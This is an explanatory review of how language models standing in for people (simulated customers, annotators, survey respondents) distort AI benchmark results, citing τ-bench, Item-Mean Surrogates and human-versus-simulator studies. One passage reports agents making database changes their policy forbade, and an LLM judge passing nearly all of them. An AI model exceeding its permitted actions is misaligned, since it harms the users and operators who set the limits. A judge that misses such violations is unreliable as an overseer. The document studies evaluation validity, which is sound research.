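# Simulated human feedback in AI experiments: how language models standing in for people distort results and comparisons

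## What simulated human feedback is and where it enters an experiment

Simulated human feedback is any response that a language model produces where an experiment calls for a response from a person. Suppose developers build a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds, and want to measure how often it solves customers' problems. They could hire people to play customers, but it is now more common to have a second language model play the customer and count how many conversations end with the right refund. The agent is the system under test, the customer is a simulated user, and the language model playing the customer is the simulator model. The result is reported as a percentage whether people or a model played the customers, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone which was used.

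A language model can take a person's place at four points in an experiment. In a conversation, it writes the messages that a customer, patient or programmer would otherwise type. The usual measure is a success rate, the share of tasks that the tested system completes according to the benchmark's own rule. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses simulated conversations to test systems across a range of service domains, with no person involved during the test.

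A language model can also act as a simulated annotator, replacing the paid labeller who reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Researchers can use its choices to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a system's output beats that of a fixed reference system. They can train models on the same choices, as in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 test bed for methods that learn from preferences.

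Simulated ratings and written critiques replace the judgement of a person who looks at one piece of work at a time. A rating, say from one to five, goes into an average. A critique goes back to the system, which tries again, so its effect shows up only in the quality of later attempts. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) used a simulated user to give such feedback on 138 long tasks because human feedback had become a bottleneck. Its final score is based on a rubric.

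Finally, a model can fill in a questionnaire in place of a respondent, often after a persona prompt, which tells it what kind of person to play. The output is the percentage of simulated respondents giving each answer or, in a survey experiment, the difference in answers between two groups. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) mentions simulating particular subpopulations in social science as one established use.

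A simulated choice, rating or survey answer is itself the measurement, so any mistake in it directly affects the result. A simulated customer's message, however, affects the success rate only through what the agent does next, so a clumsy message may not distort the rate at all, while an unusually helpful one may distort it a lot.

### The τ-bench loop

Much of the research on simulated users concerns one benchmark, *τ-bench*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote it at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

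1. The simulator model receives a private instruction. One retail task casts it as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two, Davis wants whichever saves more money. The agent never sees this text.
2. The agent receives a written policy, which sets out what it may and may not do for a customer, and a set of tools, which are functions that look up or change records. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can reach it only through the tools.
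3. The two models exchange messages. The agent has to establish who the customer is, find out what the customer wants, make the permitted changes and refuse the rest. The conversation runs until the simulator model signals that the customer has finished.
4. A program compares the database with the end state that the benchmark's authors marked as correct. It also checks that the agent passed on any facts the task required. The run succeeds only if both checks pass.

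Yao and colleagues write the success rate, the share of runs that succeed, as pass^1. They also report pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of one task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeded in c of n runs, its estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. An agent with a 70% chance on every task has a pass^4 of 0.7⁴, or 24%, while one that always solves the same 70% of tasks still scores 70%. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business workflows and found that Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% on a single run to 47.5% on twenty, while Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. In a τ-bench conversation, the simulated customer may also contribute to such a drop, since it can word things differently from run to run.

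The simulated customer does not score the agent, which is a strength of the design. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured what happens when a language model does the scoring instead. Across 2,160 airline and retail episodes, a model that judged the transcripts repeated its verdicts 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2% of episodes, compared with about 50% for random guessing. In 11 episodes the agent made a database change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them.

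The database check also has faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections from outside auditors.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated user tools as well. In its new telecom domain, the customer can switch airplane mode on or off on a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower in this setup than when the agent operated every tool itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

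GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025. Sierra reported that by 2026 frontier models routinely scored above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom domains. At that level, only a few points separate one agent from the next, and a simulated customer's mistakes can change a score by more than that.

### Simulated users before language models

Simulated human feedback is much older than current language models. In the 1990s, engineers of telephone booking systems wanted software that would learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer. Recorded calls could not supply enough trials, but a simulated caller could generate as many as the training needed. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) cites a system with around 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, when a typical collection held about a thousand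 annotated dialogues.

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical version in 1997. Their bigram model picked the caller's next action from the probabilities $P(a_u \mid a_s)$, where $a_s$ is the system's last action and $a_u$ is the user's reply. The model ignored everything earlier in the call, so its replies could be incoherent. Schatzmann and colleagues give the example of a caller who is flying from New York and also names New York as the destination. Later designs tried to prevent this by giving the caller a fixed goal. Scheffler and Young mapped every path through the conversation by hand, with the caller choosing randomly at some points and according to the goal at others. Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the caller's goal and on a record of what the caller had already mentioned.

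The agenda-based simulator of 2007 became the best known of these. It holds an explicit goal and a stack of things still to say, and updates the stack after every turn. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues trained a dialogue system against the simulator and then tested it on human subjects, with whom it did well. The human test showed that the system worked with people as well as with the simulator.

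Neural networks trained on recorded dialogues came next. All these simulators mostly chose from a short list of actions, such as giving a date or confirming a city. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still named the gap between simulator and human as the major limitation of training dialogue systems this way. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2023) was an early attempt to use prompted language models, which are not limited to such a list. With a paragraph of instructions, a model can now play a fluent customer who can respond to anything, even in a domain with no recorded calls. I would not take this fluency as evidence that the gap has closed, and several of the studies that test it find that it has not.

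### Why researchers simulate, and what they assume

The most obvious reason to simulate people is cost. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, Barres and colleagues paid about 15 cents per task, and one pass through all three domains cost roughly $40. Simulation is also faster, because researchers don't have to recruit, brief and schedule participants for each new version of an agent. Hengguang Zhou et al. (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, add that recruiting new people makes comparisons hard to repeat, whereas researchers can give a simulator model the same instructions for every agent. They can also vary the customer at will. For example, the telecom tasks in τ²-bench use persona prompts for a patient 41-year-old office administrator and an easily flustered 64-year-old retired librarian.

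Simulated users are also used in training because of the same advantages. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) points to systems that learn by reinforcement from conversations with a simulated user, and calls the simulator an easily overlooked experimental dependency. The simulator controls when the agent learns each fact, and in training it also shapes what the agent becomes good at.

All of this assumes that the result would have been much the same with people. For that to hold, the simulator needs what Balog and Zhai call validity, meaning that its behaviour matches behaviour observed in similar contexts. Checking that a simulator follows its instructions is a weaker test, because one that does could still behave unlike any real customer. Simulators do not always pass even this test. Annotators who read τ²-bench conversations found simulator errors in 47% of those from the airline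 domain, 40% from retail and 16% from telecom. Most errors were harmless, but 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively, contained one that made the task impossible to complete. At the airline rate, a flawless agent would score about 87%. The samples were small and the simulator model dates from 2025, so the exact figures will have changed.

### Two claims that need different evidence

"The system succeeds 70% of the time with users" and "system A is better than system B" can come from the same experiment, yet a simulator can support one and not the other. Suppose that four systems each face both people and simulated users, with these invented results:

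| System | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 82% |
| B | 62% | 71% |
| C | 55% | 74% |
| D | 40% | 58% |

Every simulated rate is too high, so the simulator is no guide to how often any of these systems succeeds with people. It still puts A first and D last. What matters for a comparison is whether the simulator inflates both systems equally. If it adds $b_A$ to one rate and $b_B$ to the other, then

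$$\text{simulated gap} = \text{real gap} + (b_A - b_B).$$

Errors cancel in a comparison when they are equal. Here, B's score is inflated by 9 points and C's by 19, so B's real lead of 7 points becomes a measured deficit of 3.

Rank agreement puts a number on how far two orderings match, and researchers usually report one of two coefficients. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between each system's two ranks:

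$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here B and C each move by one place, so the squared differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Kendall's correlation compares the orderings pair by pair. Four systems make six pairs, and the orderings agree on five and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Its usual symbol is also τ, but it is unrelated to the benchmark. Both coefficients run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

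Neither coefficient shows which systems were ranked differently. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead, the coefficients would still be 0.8 and 0.67, but the experiment would have picked the wrong winner. With only four systems, a high correlation can also easily arise by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8, so a simulator that ranked systems at random would reach that level one time in six.

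A simulator should not be expected to get a perfect score, because two groups of people would not match each other perfectly. The human ceiling is the score that one group of people gets when compared with another on the same measure, and it is the best a simulator could be expected to reach. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou et al. (2026) had three separate groups, 451 people in all, work through the τ-bench tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 against one another and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. Measuring that simulator against the human ceiling instead of a perfect 100 reduces its shortfall from 24 points to about 17.

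The participants in that study all talked to a single agent, built on GPT-5.2. Comparing their results with those of simulated users on the same tasks can show whether simulated users inflate that agent's success rate. It cannot show whether they would inflate a second agent's rate as much, and a claim that one agent beats another depends on this.

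## Why simulated people differ too little from one another

In most simulations, a single language model plays every participant. Researchers may give it a different age, job and goal each time, but the answers still tend to bunch together more than people's answers do. This is a problem even when the average answer is right, because researchers use the spread of the answers to judge how large an effect is and how many people they need to detect it.

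### Two sources of spread

Suppose many people rate a customer-service agent from one to five. Their ratings differ partly because some people are harder to please than others, and partly because the same person would give a slightly different rating on another day. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}.$$

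In an invented example, people have a between-person standard deviation of 1.0 and a within-person standard deviation of 0.5, so their total variance is 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The simulated participants vary just as much from one occasion to the next (0.5) but differ much less from one another (0.2), so their total variance is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

Suppose the developers improve the agent, and the average rating rises by 0.3 points for both people and simulated participants. The usual effect size divides this difference by the standard deviation, which gives 0.27 for people (0.3/√1.25) and 0.56 for the simulation (0.3/√0.29). The simulation gets the average difference right but roughly doubles the effect size, because its ratings vary less.

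The error grows when someone uses the simulation to plan a human study. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about $15.7/d^2$ people. The simulated effect size gives 51 people per group, but the real one gives about 218, which is 4.3 times as many (1.25/0.29). With only 51 per group, the study would detect the improvement about 27% of the time.

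Raising the simulator's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, adds only within-person variation, as do the random label flips in AlpacaFarm. In the example, a high enough temperature could raise the within-person variance to 1.21 and the total to 1.25, so a chart of the ratings would look about as wide as the human one. But two ratings from the same simulated participant would correlate at 0.04/1.25 = 0.03, compared with 1.0/1.25 = 0.8 for two ratings from the same person. If every participant rated ten conversations and the researchers averaged each participant's ratings, most of the spread added by the temperature would disappear, leaving the simulated averages with a variance of 0.16, compared with 1.03 for people.

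### How narrow simulated answers are

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four public datasets in which language models had answered questions on behalf of particular people. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. They also subtracted each question's average human answer from both sets and squared the correlation between the remainders, which measures how well the simulator predicts who will answer above or below the average.

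| Dataset | Simulator model | Questions | Median ratio of simulated to human SD | Squared correlation for individual differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210, held-out experiments | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 556 | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| Twin-2K-500, a survey | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| Megastudy, 18 studies | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| ANES, an election survey | GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 | 10.8% |

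SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social-science experiments. Socrates was trained on human answers from 170 of them, and the table covers the other 40. Socrates's ratio of 0.49 slightly overstates how much its answers vary, because it leaves out 28 outcomes on which the model gave the same answer for every participant. GPT-3 is the exception, as its answers varied nearly as much as people's, but on only four questions.

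A ratio of 1 would be too strict a target. Three of the simulators ran at temperature zero, so their answers had almost no within-person variation, while the human answers had plenty. Twin-2K-500 allows an adjustment for this because its participants answered the same 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variance around each question's average was stable over that time and 38.8% was noise. A simulator that reproduced every stable difference and none of the noise would have a ratio of about √0.612, or 0.78. GPT-4.1-mini's ratio of 0.58 is still well below that. The other datasets have no repeated answers, so applying the same adjustment to them is a guess.

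Ahn and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions for individuals with a much cruder method, which gave each participant the average answer of the other participants and ignored everything known about the person. The average was more accurate than the simulator in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The usual accuracy scores make such weak predictions look good because an answer near the average is rarely far wrong. On Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, but the plain average reached 92.6%.

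Few researchers check whether simulated people differ too little from one another. Among 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of people, Ahn and colleagues found 35 that checked only averages or other group-level results. Eleven tested the distribution of answers, and six checked predictions for each person over several questions. None of those six compared its simulator with the plain average.

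### Why richer personas did not help much

In the Megastudy, describing simulated people in more detail improved predictions, but even the full record left most of the stable differences between people unexplained. The squared correlation rose from 0.10% with no description to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record, which ran to about 2,100 tokens and included personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%, so the model was making some use of the right person's record.

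Simulated people seem to differ too little because most of the stable differences between real people are specific to the question, and a list of demographics and personality scores gives little hint of these. Someone may judge most products harshly and yet be very forgiving of airlines. A general description might capture a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers whatever the question, but in Twin-2K-500 this tendency made up only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points that were stable. The other 54.8 were specific to the question. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the question-specific part.

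Personas helped when they contained relevant information. On ten questions about participants' own support for various policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of stable, question-specific variance, compared with 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 questions outside that policy task.

The records probably lacked some of the necessary information, and the model probably failed to use some of what they contained. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression on the same records, using other participants' answers to each question. It predicted 9.0% of the variance in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, at least twice as much as the language models did. The regression had an advantage, since the language models never saw anyone's answers to the target questions, but it was still far below 61.2%.

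More randomness made things slightly worse. With the full record, GPT-4.1's result fell from 4.44% at temperature zero to 3.05% at its default temperature. Fine-tuning on human answers made GPT-4.1 a worse simulator in the Megastudy, even though its spread widened from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Checking only the spread would have missed that the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, and that its average answers went from 8.6 to 20.3 points away from the human averages on a 100-point scale.

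### Right direction, wrong size

When simulated answers vary too little, standardised effects should come out too large, and replication results fit this. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites a large replication project by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from published psychology experiments. Language models often produced larger effects than people had, and sometimes significant results where the original study had found none. Ahn and colleagues report that, in the same project, standard deviations within groups were 44.8% below the human ones for GPT-4 and 51.8% below for Anthropic's Claude. If the difference between two group averages stays the same, spreads that small make the effect size 1.8 times too large for GPT-4 and 2.1 times too large for Claude. The narrow spread could therefore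 explain much of the inflation, although these figures don't show how much it did explain.

In their own experiment, Hoq and Weninger had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of these people also saw an AI-generated credibility label. Three models then rated the same headlines under the same conditions, each time with a persona prompt based on one of the participants. The labels shifted ratings in the same direction in people and in all three models, but the size of the shift differed. Measured by partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variance that the labels account for, it was .003 in people, .002 in GPT-5.2, .001 in Gemma 2 9B and .168 in Llama 3.2 3B.

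Hoq and Weninger interpret the last figure as exaggerated sensitivity to the labels. But partial eta squared also rises when the leftover variance is small, so a model could score highly because the labels shift its ratings a lot or because its ratings otherwise vary little. If low variance alone explained Llama's result, its leftover variance would be about one sixty-seventh of that in the human ratings. That is extreme enough to suggest that Llama also reacted more strongly to the labels than people did. A table of raw averages and standard deviations would settle whether it did.

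How well models match people also depends on the kind of answer. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Shoppers saw 12 promotions for instant noodles and reported whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take. Most models did well on brand choice. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a correlation of 0.957 with people's choices across brands and promotions. But four of the ten models answered yes under every promotion when asked whether they would buy at all.

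The lack of variety showed most clearly in the number of packs. Moon and colleagues measured the distance between two distributions as the average number of packs per shopper that would have to be added or removed to turn one into the other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.467 packs away from the human answers, while a baseline that ignored the promotions and repeated the overall human distribution every time was 0.641 away. Gemini still captured which promotions made people buy more, with a correlation of 0.768. Asking models to reason before answering moved their distributions further from the human ones.

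Sometimes even the direction of a result differs between simulated and real people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two methods by which a writing assistant can learn a user's preferences from the user's edits. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods beat a non-learning assistant after a single edit, then stopped improving. Among 30 real participants, only one method improved between the first summary and the last. Gröner and Chiou doubt that result because all eight people in that group seemed to just cut sentences.

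The simulated edits for a children's audience were longer than the human ones (157 tokens versus 88) and repeated words more often. Longer texts tend to repeat more words, so length may partly explain the repetition. The comparison suggests a lack of variety but isn't strong evidence of it, because the human sample was small and Gröner and Chiou did not measure how much participants differed from one another.

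### Measuring variety in conversations

Conversations, unlike ratings and survey answers, have no standard deviation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) developed a substitute measure in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* and applied it to 24 simulators.

1. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation they had a statement of the user's goal, extracted by GPT-4o. Every simulator then pursued the same goals in conversations with one fixed assistant.
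2. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation: what the user asked for, how they responded, how much background they gave, their style, and what each message did, such as greeting or rejecting. The instructions told it to leave out the subject matter, so that two people could match even if one was writing a game and the other a spreadsheet.
3. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions close together.
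4. A clustering algorithm sorted the real and simulated descriptions into 500 groups. Each group stands for one way of behaving. Call the share of real conversations in group $c$ $P(c)$ and the share of simulated ones $Q(c)$.
5. They compared the two sets of shares using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric and so gives two numbers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

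The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, is large when real people often do something the simulator rarely does, so it measures missed behaviour. The backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, is large when the simulator often does something people rarely do, so it measures invented behaviour.

Suppose 30% of real users are curt, 40% neutral and 30% chatty, while a simulator is neutral 96% of the time and curt or chatty 2% of the time each. The forward divergence is 1.27 and the backward divergence is 0.73. A simulator that is merely too uniform should have a higher forward than backward divergence, because it only does things that people also do.

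Mehri and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which combines both kinds of error by comparing $P$ and $Q$ with their average. It is zero for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap at all. To estimate how low the divergence could reasonably go, they matched each real conversation with one from a different person who had a similar goal.

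| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion, trained to simulate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to simulate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another. The gap on writing was wider. UserLM-8b's lead on writing may be partly an artefact, because its training data also came from WildChat.

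Gemini 3.1 Pro's forward and backward divergences on coding were almost the same, at 0.260 and 0.256, and most other simulators showed a similar balance. So these simulators left out some of what people do and replaced it with something else, rather than just covering a narrower range of human behaviour. For Gemini, the descriptions most typical of the missing behaviour involved terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders. The added behaviour included thanks, greetings, farewells and a great deal of enthusiasm.

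Mehri and colleagues see a loss of variety in the kinds of action that coding messages perform. Forward divergences there tended to exceed backward ones; for GPT-5.4, they were 0.948 and 0.615. But comparing real people with other real people gave a proportionally similar imbalance, 0.630 and 0.414, so the imbalance could come from the measure or the matching rather than from the simulators.

The method did well in its designers' tests. Given three behaviour descriptions, two of them from the same group, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Changing the number of groups from 50 to 2,000 hardly altered the ranking of simulators. A bigger worry is that the real users talked to ChatGPT while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model. People adjust to whoever they are talking to, so some of the gap between real and simulated users may come from the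 different assistants. The method also cannot separate differences between people from variation within one person, because it compares whole collections of conversations and does not follow individual users across several of them.

### Larger models and mixtures of models

Using a larger simulator model does not reliably solve the problem. Divergence fell steadily with size in the Gemma and gpt-oss families. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model did best, but the 9-billion-parameter model beat the 35-billion one on both tasks. Llama-3.1-8B came closer to real users than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. On coding, humanlm-opinion matched the best commercial models with only 8 billion parameters, so what a model is trained to do seems to matter at least as much as its size.

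Mixing models worked a little better. Mehri and colleagues picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. On coding, combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence to 0.226, from 0.246 for Gemini alone, the better of the two. That closed about 9% of the gap between Gemini and the human-to-human level. On writing, the same combination lowered the divergence only from 0.466 to 0.459.

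For fixed groups, an even mixture of two simulators can't have a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence from people than the average of the two simulators' divergences. The mixture beats the better simulator only if the two make different mistakes. On coding, Gemma-4-31B and UserLM-8b had divergences of 0.297 and 0.349 alone and 0.270 when mixed. Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved too similarly for mixing to help, and adding the weaker Haiku raised the divergence from 0.297 to 0.346. Such similarity was common. In 30% of the comparisons between simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, and most models were much closer to one another than to people.

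A mixture of models can add between-person variation, which a higher temperature cannot, because each model keeps its own manner throughout a conversation. But language models do not differ from one another in the ways that people do. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics from personality to anxiety. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model answered as if it had feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it favoured socially desirable answers. A researcher who used 50 models as 50 respondents would get some variety, but much of it would be in how readily the models described themselves as having human experiences such as dizziness.

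### What might cause the lack of variety

Researchers have proposed three explanations. They are compatible with one another, and only one has had anything like a direct test.

Developers first train a language model to predict text written by a huge range of people, then train it further to be a helpful, polite assistant. This second stage, called post-training, could remove curt or confused ways of talking. Mehri and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of Qwen3.5-4B from before and after post-training as simulated users. On writing, the earlier version was closer to real people, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.557 against 0.609, and it also did better on both KL divergences.

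They rightly call the result preliminary, because it comes from one small model and one task. Undoing post-training closed only about 9% of the distance between the finished model and real users, so even if the result holds up elsewhere, something else must account for the rest. Plisiecki and colleagues also suspect that post-training produces the dimension they found. They cite work by Binz and colleagues that found post-training makes models less like people, but their own experiment did not compare models before and after it. GPT-3's nearly human spread on the election survey is also consistent with post-training being a cause, since GPT-3 is much older than the other simulators in the table, but it is weak evidence because the survey had only four questions and a different set of participants.

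**Averaging over people.** A persona prompt fits many people. Asked how a 40-year-old nurse would answer, a model may give the most typical answer for such nurses, which loses the differences among them. The simulated answers do resemble averages. In the Megastudy, the average simulated answer to a question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer. GPT-4.1 also made its largest errors on mostly the same questions where predicting the average answer for everyone would have been least accurate.

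The wording of the prompt may make simulated people more alike. Plisiecki and colleagues had their 50 models fill in the questionnaires under three prompts. One left open who was answering, and another asked for the answers of a "prototypical human". Answers varied less between models under the "prototypical human" prompt than under the open one. Since those models were all playing the same typical person, the result does not show how much a set of distinct simulated people would vary. Still, a researcher who wants variety should probably not ask for a typical human.

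*Item-Mean Surrogates* reports results that averaging alone can't explain. If a simulator gave each participant the true average answer of everyone who fits that participant's description, its squared correlation with the individual answers would equal the square of its standard-deviation ratio. GPT-4.1's ratio of 0.63 in the Megastudy would imply a squared correlation of about 40%, but the measured figure was 4.4%. The model's answers changed quite a lot from one persona to the next, but mostly in ways unrelated to how the people differed. No study here tests whether averaging happens inside the model, so it remains a plausible description of the output.

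**Stereotyped personas.** If models relied on stereotypes, we would expect their answers to vary with the persona without matching those of the actual person. A simulator might make every conservative sceptical of the news and every 64-year-old librarian bad with phones. This would exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. Adding more demographic detail to a persona prompt could then make the problem worse, which is also a concern for persona methods in conversation.

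The evidence that models stereotype the people they simulate is thin and mixed. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, two models exaggerated the influence of political affiliation on how raters responded to the credibility labels, with a partial eta squared of .008 in Gemma and .011 in Llama against .002 in people. GPT-5.2 showed almost no such influence. On a simpler test, the models understated partisanship. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. Stereotyping should have widened that gap, but it was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and zero for Llama. Stereotyping remains a conjecture until someone tests it properly by comparing the spread within and between groups for the same questions in people and simulators.

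## How simulated users make conversations easier than real people do

Simulated customers vary too little, and the typical one also behaves differently from the typical person, often in ways that save the agent work. The fullest evidence comes from Xuhui Zhou et al., who had real people play the customers in τ-bench and kept the tasks, the agent and the scoring program the same.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

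The 451 participants lived in the US, had a median age of 37 and came from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each participant read a task's instructions beside a chat window, played the customer described in a conversation with the GPT-5.2 agent, and then filled in a survey. Each of the three groups covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations and a human ceiling for every measure.

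The same agent also assisted 31 simulator models, each of which went through the tasks three times. Eighteen were proprietary models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and nine were open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. The other four (CoSER-8B, UserLM-8B, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM-opinion) had extra training to imitate people.

The researchers had GPT-5 grade how well each participant had played the role and answered the survey, and they analysed only the human conversations that passed. As a check, one researcher graded 51 conversations by hand. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these, 34 of them correctly, and rejected six good ones. The filter removes people who made no effort or invented details. It may also remove some who were just careless or confused, as real customers often are, so the human baseline could be a little too cooperative.

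### Four differences in behaviour

Xuhui Zhou et al. compared communication style, the information in each message, signs of uncertainty and reactions to errors. They did this by matching words and patterns, so "please" marks a message as polite and "instead" marks a change of approach. These are some of the largest gaps they report:

| Customers' messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
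| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Order numbers, emails and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1%, CoSER-8B 16.5% |

Politeness alone probably does little to make the agent's task easier. Short messages matter more, because the agent has to work out what they refer to, and people sent them 29 times as often as GPT-4o did. The difference in style also appears when measured without the word lists. A separate classifier rated 70% of the default simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

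A customer who starts by giving every identifier the agent needs to find the right record spares the agent from deciding what to ask. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, while people wrote 32% of theirs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two messages make up a larger share of any short conversation, even if the customer volunteers nothing. But *UserProxyBench*, which scores simulated users against their private instructions, also found that the most common fault was early disclosure, meaning that the user gives information before the agent asks for it.

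In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, then confirmed the item, the order number and a PayPal refund in a single message. GPT-4o needed three messages, compared with the participant's eight. Some of that difference was probably luck, because the agent hit an authentication error after the participant's message and had to ask again, even though both had supplied the same name and ZIP code.

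The figures on uncertainty fit less well with the idea that simulated customers are easier to deal with. UserLM-8B sounded certain ten times as often as people, which leaves the agent with little to clear up. GPT-4o expressed doubt twice as often as people, but its doubts didn't always give the agent more to do. In a luggage exchange, the customer it played wondered about being cursed with bad luck while giving the agent another email address to try. A human participant, by contrast, really didn't know which order to return, and the agent had to help work that out.

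Reactions to errors may matter most, because a patient customer can help an agent recover from a mistake. In one airline task, a reservation turned out not to be the trip the customer wanted to change. The human participant ended up bluntly repeating "Wrong reservation", even though they had supplied its number. The customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. People also used accusatory language more often than any simulator.

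This comparison counts all of a customer's messages, including those that do not follow a mistake, so it shows how often customers sounded annoyed or changed course but not how they responded to particular errors. The pattern also varies by model. GPT-4o changed course more than twice as often as people, but on the 50-task subset GPT-5-mini did so less often than people, in 8% of messages compared with 12%.

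### What happened to the success rate

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with human customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. If the conversations were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two such rates would be about 5.6 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the highest rate, but it might explain a rate only a few points above 63.6%.

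Xuhui Zhou et al. say that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment swapped one whole customer for another, so it can't show which behaviour raised the success rate. That would require changing one behaviour at a time.

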